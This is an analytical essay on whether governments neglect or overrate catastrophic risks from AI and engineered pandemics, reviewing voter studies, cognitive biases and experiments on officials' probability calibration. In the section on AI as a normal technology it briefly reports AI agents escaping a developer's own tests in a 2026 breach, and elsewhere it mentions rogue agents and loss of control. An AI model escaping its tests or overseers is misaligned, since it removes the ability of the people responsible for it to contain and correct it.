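*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that rare catastrophes are a different problem from a tragedy of the commons, in which, for example, fishing fleets may ruin a shared sea by each catching too much. Societies sometimes learn from experience how to prevent a tragedy of the commons. But people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember an example, and they have no example of a disaster that has never happened. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths. And the law does little to deter companies that create such risks, since a company can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe and the courts might not survive it.

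Legal liability is a weak deterrent to catastrophe because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that kills ten million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the harm is $100 trillion, but the company can lose at most 1% of that. A purely selfish company would therefore take far too little care, even if it estimated the risk correctly. Governments could correct this with compulsory insurance or safety rules, so weak deterrence gives them a reason to act and does less to explain why they don't.

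The lack of a precedent may matter less than Wiener thinks. *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that disaster films have given the public vivid pictures of many catastrophes, and that people struggle more with the probabilities. A congressman played a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing in 2025, so at least some politicians can imagine machines out of control. Pandemics do have precedents, but these haven't always led to lasting preparation. Covid-19 killed over a million Americans, yet five years later the US health department began to wind down its mRNA vaccine projects.

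Numbness has better support. Nathan and Hyams cite a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which suggests that people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some survive. This attitude would affect how people judge the risks from AI and engineered pathogens equally. But someone who doesn't consider extinction uniquely bad can still want to prevent billions of deaths, so the study is weak evidence that governments spend too little on preventing disasters that some people would survive.

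### Biases that point both ways

In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, listed mental errors that could distort judgements of global risks. One is scope neglect, where people's concern hardly grows with the size of the problem. In an experiment he describes, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If officials respond to human deaths the same way, they will badly undervalue precautions against the largest disasters. Kunreuther and Heal also argue in *Managing Catastrophic Risk* (2012) that behavioural biases lead people to delay protective investments until it is too late.

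Yudkowsky's list also includes errors that make people overestimate risks. For example, people tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. The release of an engineered virus by a fake biotechnology company using AI, as in the Munich exercise, can't be more likely than the release of one by anyone at all.

A list of biases therefore can't show whether officials underestimate or exaggerate rare disasters. Governments also have analysts, standard methods and outside reviewers to correct individual mistakes, though Britain's planning before Covid-19 shows that these safeguards can all miss the same problem. To find out which way officials err, researchers would have to test officials themselves.

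### Whether voters reward prevention

Voters could lead governments to neglect rare disasters even if officials judged every risk perfectly. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They effectively compared each county with itself over time, after allowing for national swings between the parties.

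Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, as one would expect if presidents followed these incentives.

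Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by looking at later damage. A 1% increase in preparedness over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49 million. Each dollar spent therefore prevented about $7.37 in damage in one cycle. They assumed that the benefit would continue but shrink by about a third every four years, to account for wear and the interest the money could have earned, which gave a total benefit of about $15 per dollar.

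That figure is quite uncertain, since the published standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next dollar would save less if officials had already chosen the most useful projects. But even $3 is a good return, so the case for more preparedness doesn't depend on the exact number.

The study's detailed results don't support very well the common summary that voters are short-sighted. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. This is discouraging for efforts to prevent catastrophes, because testing AI models or screening DNA orders benefits everyone a little and gives no individual a payment.

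Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters don't care about preventing disasters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to fund one or the other. A governor gained 3.3 times as much support by spending more on prevention as by spending more on relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also prioritised prevention.

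People may say this in a survey and vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved nine of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990, or 82%, compared with 75% of those on all subjects. But with only 11 on prevention, one more defeat would have put their approval rate below the average.

Both studies could be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey told people what each governor had done, but real voters see the relief on the news and may never learn that someone strengthened a dam. Politicians may also misread their voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than preparation before it. If so, part of the problem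 is a mistaken belief, which is much easier to correct than short-sightedness.

The 2023 survey found similar support for preventing natural and public health disasters, so the result probably extends to pandemics. It did not cover AI. But most Americans want independent safety standards for AI companies, so voter indifference is a poor explanation for the lack of a federal AI safety law.

### Who pays for safety

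A country that pays for global safety gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to let others pay. Posner adds that large countries may hold back even when they could afford to pay for everyone, because they don't want to encourage others to contribute nothing.

Companies have a similar problem. Kunreuther and Heal argue that people at risk may rationally neglect their own protection when their safety also depends on what others do. Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that would ruin all of them. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 9.6%. A developer that made its own systems perfectly safe would still face a 7.8% risk from the others. It might decide that safety wasn't worth the expense, although all five would be better off if a government required everyone to pay for it.

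Some economists extend this reasoning to knowledge. Nathan and Hyams give the example of a method for making a dangerous pathogen, whose discoverer doesn't bear the consequences if somebody else misuses it. They mention taxes or limits on certain research as possible remedies. The problem is probably worse in biology than for the largest AI models, because one person can copy a published method while only a few companies can afford to train such a model. This difference disappears once a developer releases a model for anyone to download.

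Lobbying can make neglect worse. A safety rule might cost a handful of companies billions of dollars, while each citizen gains very little. If a rule lowered the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people by 0.1 percentage points, the average person's chance of dying in it would fall by about 1.2 in a million. At $10 million a life, that is worth $12 to them, which is too little to hire a lobbyist over. In Britain, the industry and its supporters have met ministers hundreds of times.

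But AI companies don't all want the same thing, and some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who run or work for these companies. California passed its AI safety laws even though many of the companies are based there. Lobbying probably explains even less about DNA screening. Several large sellers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, and a legal requirement would mainly burden competitors that don't.

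### Rivalry with China

Two governments can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still race each other to build it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if neither the United States nor China races, 6% if one does and 10% if both do. Suppose also that each would accept five extra percentage points of risk to gain the lead, and the same increase to avoid falling behind. The table shows the result for the United States, which is the value of its position minus the risk.

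| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States slows down | −2 | −11 |
| The United States races | −1 | −10 |

The United States does slightly better by racing, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and end up at −10, although both would prefer −2. Neither has underestimated anything, and a verifiable agreement would help both.

But rivalry doesn't justify every decision to race. In this example, each country's racing adds four points of risk, which is less than the five it would accept for the lead. If a president thought that American racing added eight points, slowing down would be better whatever China did. A government that races must therefore either think that its own racing adds fairly little danger or value the lead very highly.

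The argument applies much less to pathogens. A lead in contagious weapons is of little use to a country whose own people would catch the disease, and China gains no obvious advantage if American companies screen DNA orders. Rivalry could still discourage strict rules for the biotechnology industry as a whole.

### When fear outruns the odds

Posner thought people ignore small risks, but Parson points out that psychologists have also found that people tend to overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. Rogue AI and engineered plagues have all three traits.

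The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls one version of this error "probability neglect". When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which students would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would typically pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. If legislators think about extinction as the students thought about the shock, they might support the same law whether the risk was 10% or 0.01%.

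But in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein accepts that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future. Probability neglect seems to predict sudden swings in concern better than it predicts constant exaggeration. The alarm in Congress after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 fits this pattern, but it could also have been a reasonable response to that summer's AI hacking incidents.

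Precautions can also be dangerous. Sunstein contrasts cost–benefit analysis with the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation even when nobody knows whether a risk is serious. Taken literally, the principle could forbid both regulating and not regulating, since either might cause harm. Slower AI development might delay new medicines, and a ban on research with dangerous viruses might delay a vaccine. Some proposals would also give governments enormous power. Nathan and Hyams report that Nick Bostrom sees unknown threats from new technology as a strong reason for a world government and unprecedented surveillance of individuals. A libertarian review, *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours* (2006), accuses Posner of trying to frighten people into accepting a bigger state.

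These drawbacks matter a good deal for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, because someone would have to enforce it. They are a much weaker reason to reject safety tests or DNA screening, which need no new surveillance of ordinary citizens.

### Agencies that gain from a threat

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants. The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Overblown* (2006) that American officials did this with terrorism. An official who plays down a threat may ruin their career if an attack follows, while one who exaggerates it rarely suffers. Agencies and contractors also receive more money when the threat looks larger. Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart later calculated that the increase in American domestic security spending after 2001 would have been worthwhile only if it stopped about four attacks a day on the scale of the car bombing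 attempted in Times Square in 2010.

Mueller and Posner seem to disagree about blame. Posner argues that politicians ignore disasters that will probably happen after they leave office, while Mueller argues that officials exaggerate them for fear of being blamed. Both could be right at different times. Before a first attack, few people blame officials for ignoring the risk, but afterwards officials don't want to be responsible for a second. Some of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed similarly said that governance improves only after a disaster. If so, governments would neglect engineered pandemics until one happened, then perhaps spend too much on preventing another of the same kind.

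Someone could object that Mueller judges security spending against ordinary terrorist attacks, when much of it may be meant to prevent a far larger one. If the spending even slightly reduced the chance of a nuclear explosion in a city, the result could change completely. Advocates of biosecurity could make the same argument, but it would justify almost any budget if they didn't have to support the probability with evidence.

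Mueller's argument applies to some AI risks more than others. Intelligence and military agencies have good reason to emphasize foreign hackers and China's progress, because their job is to counter them. But hardly any agency depends on the fear that an American company will lose control of its own system. CAISI comes closest, and its small budget makes it a weak lobby. Campaign groups and safety researchers do depend on that fear for donations and jobs, so they have an incentive to exaggerate too. That incentive is a good reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

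### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that officials should treat AI like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between what AI can do in a laboratory and how quickly people put it to use. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to find faults. Operators can also limit what a system may access, monitor it and shut it down, even if it is more capable than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a catastrophe caused by AI with aims of its own is too speculative to justify drastic controls. They want governments to make society more resilient and gather better evidence.

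They had also argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. This is close to Fischhoff's objection to Posner, but it applies to low estimates, such as 0.01%, as much as to high ones, such as 10%.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens part of their argument, because the agents escaped from a developer's own tests, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks gave no protection. Their case for resilience holds up better, since the breach did no catastrophic harm, but it is unclear whether ordinary defences would contain a more capable system.

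Slow adoption gives little protection against a biological attack, because an attacker needs only one working system and doesn't need a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would counter this threat with defences outside the AI model, such as DNA screening and disease surveillance. An official who followed their advice would therefore spend more on biosecurity.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with several forecasters who expect much faster progress, including Daniel Kokotajlo. The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI might transform the world, but they agreed that alignment remained unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments needed to be better able to follow what developers were doing. Narayanan and Kapoor's work therefore doesn't justify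 a government's failure to act on any of these points.

### Who studies catastrophe, and how

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticize researchers instead of governments. According to Beard and Hobson's summary in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp charge that the study of existential risk has been elitist and limited in its methods. A small and unrepresentative group, many of whom hoped that technology would transform humanity, chose which dangers to study. If its members share values and assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence that they have found the largest risks. Cremer and Kemp want wider participation and more attention to how several problems can combine.

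Beard and Hobson trace some of the field's habits to flood myths, in which one sudden disaster strikes and a few people survive because someone warned them. People still often ask researchers which single danger is the most worrying. Slow disasters with many causes make worse stories, so they may get too little attention. That could matter for AI, since some security practitioners expect people to lose control of it gradually.

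None of this shows that the familiar warnings are exaggerated. Beard and Hobson say that ideas shaped by old stories are not necessarily wrong, and an assessment that included more ways for disasters to combine might well produce a higher total risk. The criticism makes expert estimates a less trustworthy benchmark, which about equally weakens the claims that officials are too complacent and that they are too alarmed. It applies less to AI than it once did, because the Delphi study drew on hundreds of experts from many countries, though they were partly self-selected.

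### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Other critics say talk of extinction distracts governments from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and fraud. These critics assume that attention is limited and that dramatic dangers get more than their share of it. If so, a speech about rogue superintelligence might benefit AI companies by drawing attention away from their current products.

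Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In 2025 they reported three experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

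This is good evidence that one worry doesn't automatically displace another in people's minds, but weaker evidence about governments, because a parliamentary committee that spends an hour on superintelligence can't spend the same hour on fraud. Researchers could test for this competition by comparing hearings and staff time before and after a surge of interest in extinction. The same competition probably exists within biosecurity, where a health ministry may have to choose between working on engineered pathogens and on infections that hospitals already treat. Better disease surveillance would help with both, so the conflict there may be milder.

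### Telling neglect from a decision to wait

A government that does nothing about a risk may have neglected it or may have good reason to wait. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, offers a way to tell the two cases apart. He says that when a possible harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, which means paying something now to keep the ability to act once they know more.

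Suppose a strict safety rule costs $10 billion a year and would prevent a disaster costing $200 billion. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in which case the disaster has a 20% chance of happening each year. The yearly risk is then 2% and the expected loss is $4 billion, so the rule isn't worth its cost. But if officials could find out through testing whether the danger was real, they would impose the rule only when it was needed. It would then prevent an expected loss of $40 billion a year at a cost of $10 billion, a net gain of $30 billion. Since there is a 10% chance that the rule is needed, the testing programme is worth up to $3 billion a year.

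An official who had thought this through would reject the rule but pay for the tests, whereas one who had neglected the danger would neither adopt the rule nor pay for the tests. The most useful evidence is therefore whether a government that declines to regulate still pays to learn more. Such a government should also be able to say in advance what evidence would change its mind, and keep the staff and legal powers to respond in time.

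By this standard, Britain looks more like a government with a reason to wait. It has no general law on the most powerful AI models, but it tests them and plans a unit to investigate rogue agents. The United States is harder to judge. CAISI also tests models, but on a small, flat budget, and the administration has stopped it from publishing the results. Officials may still read the results privately, so they could also have a reason to wait. But President Trump has called the danger a hoax, which suggests otherwise, since someone waiting for evidence has no reason to dismiss the question.

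For biology, the ability to make a new vaccine quickly is the kind of option Sunstein has in mind, and it is worth paying for even if an engineered pandemic is unlikely. Closing vaccine projects is therefore hard to defend as patience, unless officials really believe the vaccines wouldn't work, as the American health secretary says he does.

Waiting also becomes riskier when a step can't be undone. A government can close a laboratory it has licensed, but it can't recall a published recipe for a pathogen or an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials who want to wait for better evidence have a reason to control such releases in the meantime, because evidence that arrives after a release may be too late to use.

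## Experiments on how officials judge probability and risk

Known human biases can lead people to overestimate or underestimate risk, so several researchers have given officials and politicians the kind of test psychologists usually give students. In some tests, participants rate how likely a statement is to be true, and in others they choose between a safe policy and a gamble.

### Calibration

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose an intelligence officer reads 20 reports of secret weapons programmes. She gives ten a 90% chance of being true, and six turn out to be true. She gives the other ten a 10% chance, and three turn out to be true.

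She is overconfident about both groups, because her probabilities are too close to certainty. This made her overestimate the danger in the first group, where she expected nine programmes and there were six, and underestimate it in the second, where she expected one and there were three. Her total was nearly right, since she expected ten programmes across all 20 reports and there were nine.

Overconfidence is therefore a different fault from complacency, because an official can be too sure either that AI will escape human control or that it won't.

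### Nearly 2,000 security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023, at four colleges that train military officers and civilian officials. About three-quarters were serving in the armed forces, and the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Participation exceeded 90% in most groups, so self-selection is a much smaller problem than in the 2026 survey of American security practitioners.

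Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about facts Friedman could check immediately, and a few were forecasts. The table compares the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, and with 775 online workers who took the same survey as one group of officials.

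| Probability stated | True, security officials | True, volunteer forecasters | True, online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | – | – |
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% | – | – |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the online workers and much more overconfident than the volunteers, though the volunteers answered different questions, which may have been easier. When officials were certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

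Friedman scored each answer by its squared error, so lower scores are better. A 90% estimate scores 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1) if the statement is true and 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) if it is false. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials would have scored better by answering 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25.

The statements the officials rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence lowered their scores by more than their knowledge raised them. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

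Smaller studies of real intelligence work disagree. Friedman cites one that found Canadian analysts too cautious across 1,514 forecasts. Another found that 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and then improved. Those analysts had time, colleagues and reviewers, while Friedman's officials answered a quick survey. His results are better evidence about a minister's first reaction to a warning than about a national risk register that departments spend months preparing. First reactions can still shape major decisions. Friedman argues that senior members of the Bush administration invaded Iraq on the intuition that it would be easy to stabilize.

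### A lean towards "yes"

The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. To check that the wording of particular questions didn't cause this, Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions. For example, half of the officials might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. They added up to 110% on average and exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

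Friedman thinks this tendency may contribute to threat inflation. People asked whether a rival is building a bomb find it easier to imagine how the answer could be yes. But people lean towards whatever statement they are asked to judge, including reassuring ones. An official asked whether the country's pandemic plans are adequate might lean towards yes for the same reason, much as British officials overrated their defences before Covid-19. The experiment therefore doesn't show that officials exaggerate dangers in general.

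The result does raise a doubt about surveys of catastrophic risk, which normally ask for the chance that a disaster will happen. Answers to the two versions of the question added up to 110%, so each was about five points too high. An error of that size hardly matters for an estimate of 50%, but the survey of American practitioners used 5% as its threshold for a substantial chance of an AI catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the error is close to five points for very unlikely events. A future survey could easily test this by asking half of its respondents for the chance of reaching 2050 without a catastrophe.

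### What two minutes of training did

Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short account of how overconfident earlier groups had been, with a chart. The officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see it. Lower scores are better, so this was an improvement, but the officials who read the account still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

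Nearly all of the improvement came from the training making officials less sure of their answers. The average distance between an answer and 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23. The training did not cover the subjects of the questions.

An official who has learned to move every answer towards 50% will lower a 95% estimate but raise a 1% estimate. In a survey about catastrophes, officials with such training might therefore appear more worried about engineered pandemics without having learned anything about pathogens. Friedman tested each group only once, so his results don't show whether the caution lasted beyond the survey.

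### Politicians and a deadly disease

Elected politicians have taken a different test, devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the standard version, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and participants choose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group sees the same programmes described by the number of deaths, so the first becomes one in which 400 people will certainly die. The outcomes are identical, so if people chose consistently, both groups would choose the gamble equally often.

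Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave a version of this problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2017). Of the 154 members who answered, about 41% of those who read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 80% of those who read about deaths. Among 1,557 citizens, the figures were 36% and 71% (*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*). Sheffer and Loewen also found that the wording changed the choice in a later experiment with 440 American local politicians (*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, 2018).

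A health minister's decision about a real outbreak might therefore depend partly on whether an adviser talked about survivors or victims. Pacific Standard's headline about the experiment, *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014), is fair for this task. However, neither programme is the wrong choice, since both would save 200 people on average. The experiment also gave politicians the exact odds, so it is much better evidence of how they choose once they know a probability than of how they would estimate one.

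### Very small odds

People usually give very small probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. This is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people depart from strict calculation when they face risk. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) tested the theory on Dutch members of parliament and found that they made the predicted errors, but to a somewhat smaller degree than other people. Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* reports that the members were less prone than a group of students to overweight very small probabilities.

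This could make politicians look complacent when they are only calculating more accurately. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of occurring, so the expected loss is $1 billion. A voter who treats the 1% as 4% would support spending up to $4 billion to prevent it, while a politician who treats it as 2% would stop at $2 billion. The voter would think the politician was neglecting the danger, although both would be willing to spend more than the expected loss.

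The finding seems to contradict Posner, who thought that most people dismiss very small probabilities. Both could be right, because Linde and Vis gave their participants the odds, while Posner was writing about dangers that busy officials may never consider.

Other evidence on politicians' appetite for risk is mixed. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians broke the same rules of consistent choice as students, but less badly. They were less cautious than students about possible gains and less inclined to gamble when they faced losses. In *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013), German legislators described themselves as far more willing to take risks than the public did, and more willing than even self-employed people did. This finding comes from a survey, though, and politicians may like to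 think of themselves as bold.

Linde and Vis also found that members seemed to judge gains and losses more by votes than by policy. If this holds outside the experiment, ministers who are behind in the polls might gamble on skipping an unpopular precaution that they might have funded when they were ahead, even if their estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

### Waiting for a benefit, and keeping to a plan

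Sheffer and colleagues also tested whether politicians are unusually impatient, as theories about short terms of office would suggest. Participants could build a community centre in six months with $10 million, or wait two years for a larger sum. On average, the politicians agreed to wait once the larger sum reached $14.3 million and citizens once it reached $14.6 million, a difference well within the margin of error.

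Both the politicians and the citizens were very impatient. Growth from $10 million to $14.3 million in a year and a half is about 27% a year (1.43^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.27). At that rate, preventing $100 billion of damage ten years from now would be worth only about $9 billion today. The true rate is probably lower, because the sums on offer rose in steps, so someone willing to wait for $12.5 million could not show it until the offer reached $14 million. Nearly a third of the politicians and half of the citizens gave inconsistent answers, which the averages exclude.

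Politicians who saw a version of the question in which an election was approaching required about $0.6 million more, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. So the experiment gives little support to the theory of short terms. If governments neglect distant disasters out of impatience, voters seem to be impatient too.

The clearest difference between politicians and citizens concerned a scenario about a disappointing loan programme. The government had invested $500 million and got back either $300 million or $450 million. The department in charge wanted another $100 million, and projected that this would recover both the new money and the earlier shortfall. Of the politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to stick with a failing policy because of what has already been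 spent on it.

It seems at least as likely that the politicians trusted the department's forecast more than the citizens did. Anyone who believed the projection had a good reason to vote yes, because spending $100 million would bring back either $150 million or $300 million. Politicians were also slightly less likely to continue when the shortfall was larger, the opposite of what one would expect if past losses were driving them to keep spending (although this difference, too, could be chance). Such trust could be just as dangerous in pandemic planning, where a minister may have only a department's assurance that its plan will work.

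Sheffer and colleagues also found that 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose whichever economic plan the question presented as the current one. They say this shows that politicians are more attached to existing policies, but a three-point gap is too small to establish a difference. The preference for the existing plan is large in both groups. It would favour leaving AI agents unregulated in a country that has no rules on them, and keeping such rules once they existed.

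### Whether officials differ from everyone else

Political scientists have long argued about whether experience makes leaders think differently from the public. Joshua Kertzer combined the results of many experiments that gave the same task to elites and ordinary people. Vis and Stolwijk report that the effects usually did not differ significantly between the groups in size or direction. When the groups' attitudes differed, it was mostly because elites are older, better educated and more often male.

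Friedman's comparison with online workers fits this pattern, as does an experiment that Vis and Stolwijk ran with Dutch local councillors and students. They described a woman who sounded like a feminist, then asked how likely she was to be a bank employee and how likely she was to be a bank employee active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, but many councillors said it was, as did a slightly larger share of students.

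A lack of significant differences is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few politicians agree to take part in experiments. With 150 politicians, the margin of error is about eight percentage points even before researchers divide them into groups, so researchers could miss fairly large differences. Still, it seems reasonable to expect officials to make most of the errors that psychologists have found in the public. Professional experience probably doesn't protect officials from these errors, and there is little sign that it makes the errors worse.

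### A public event at Harvard

Only one of these studies directly measured people's views on an AI catastrophe, and its participants were not officials. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

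The 89 participants estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

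This audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and was far more worried than most people before it began. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered a similar question with 5%. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 40 filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The study had no comparison group, those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker helped write the paper.

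Most of the British parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed knew little about AI, so they were probably more like the 15 newcomers than the rest of the audience. The result suggests that an hour of persuasion can change such people's estimates. But it is based on nine people, and the change doesn't show that their new estimates were more accurate.

The audience also became more confident in its answers, especially the newcomers. Friedman's training made officials less confident, and in his study the most certain officials tended to be the least accurate. A briefing that leaves a legislator more worried and more certain may therefore improve their judgement of the risk but worsen their judgement of how certain they should be. A better test would randomly assign officials to hear the case for alarm, the case against it or an unrelated talk, and question them again months later.

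### From routine questions to events that have never happened

None of these experiments measured officials' estimates of the chance of an AI or biological catastrophe, and Friedman's corrections don't directly apply to such estimates. He advises officials who think something is unlikely to consider putting its chance nearer 40% than 10%. That is sensible for the kind of statement in his survey but gives absurd results for rare disasters. A straight line through his figures for 10% and 90% would turn an estimate of zero into a chance of about 29%, even for an event that is almost certain not to happen.

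The rule fails because many of the statements in the survey were true. If half were true, the odds that any one statement was true were even before officials judged it. Of the statements they rated 10% likely, 32% were true, which is odds of 32 to 68, or about 0.47 to 1. A 10% rating therefore roughly halved the odds.

Now suppose the same official has the same feeling about a type of disaster that happens in 1% of cases. Halving those odds gives a chance of about 0.5%, far below the 10% she would state. If such disasters happen in 20% of cases, halving the odds gives about 10%, so her estimate is about right. Her instincts are equally good in both examples, but whether she overestimates or underestimates the danger depends on how common such disasters are, and nobody knows that for runaway AI or engineered pandemics.

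Practice can't easily fix this. Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes every week, but years without a rare catastrophe give officials very little evidence of whether they underestimated its probability, as the old forecasts of terrorist attacks showed.

Routine questions are more useful for judging how sure an official should sound. An official who has been wrong a quarter of the time when completely certain should not call an AI catastrophe impossible or inevitable. Friedman's survey takes about 20 minutes per group to run and score, so a government could use it to learn which of the people who write its risk assessments tend to be too certain. The government would still need other evidence to tell whether their estimates of the rarest dangers were too low.
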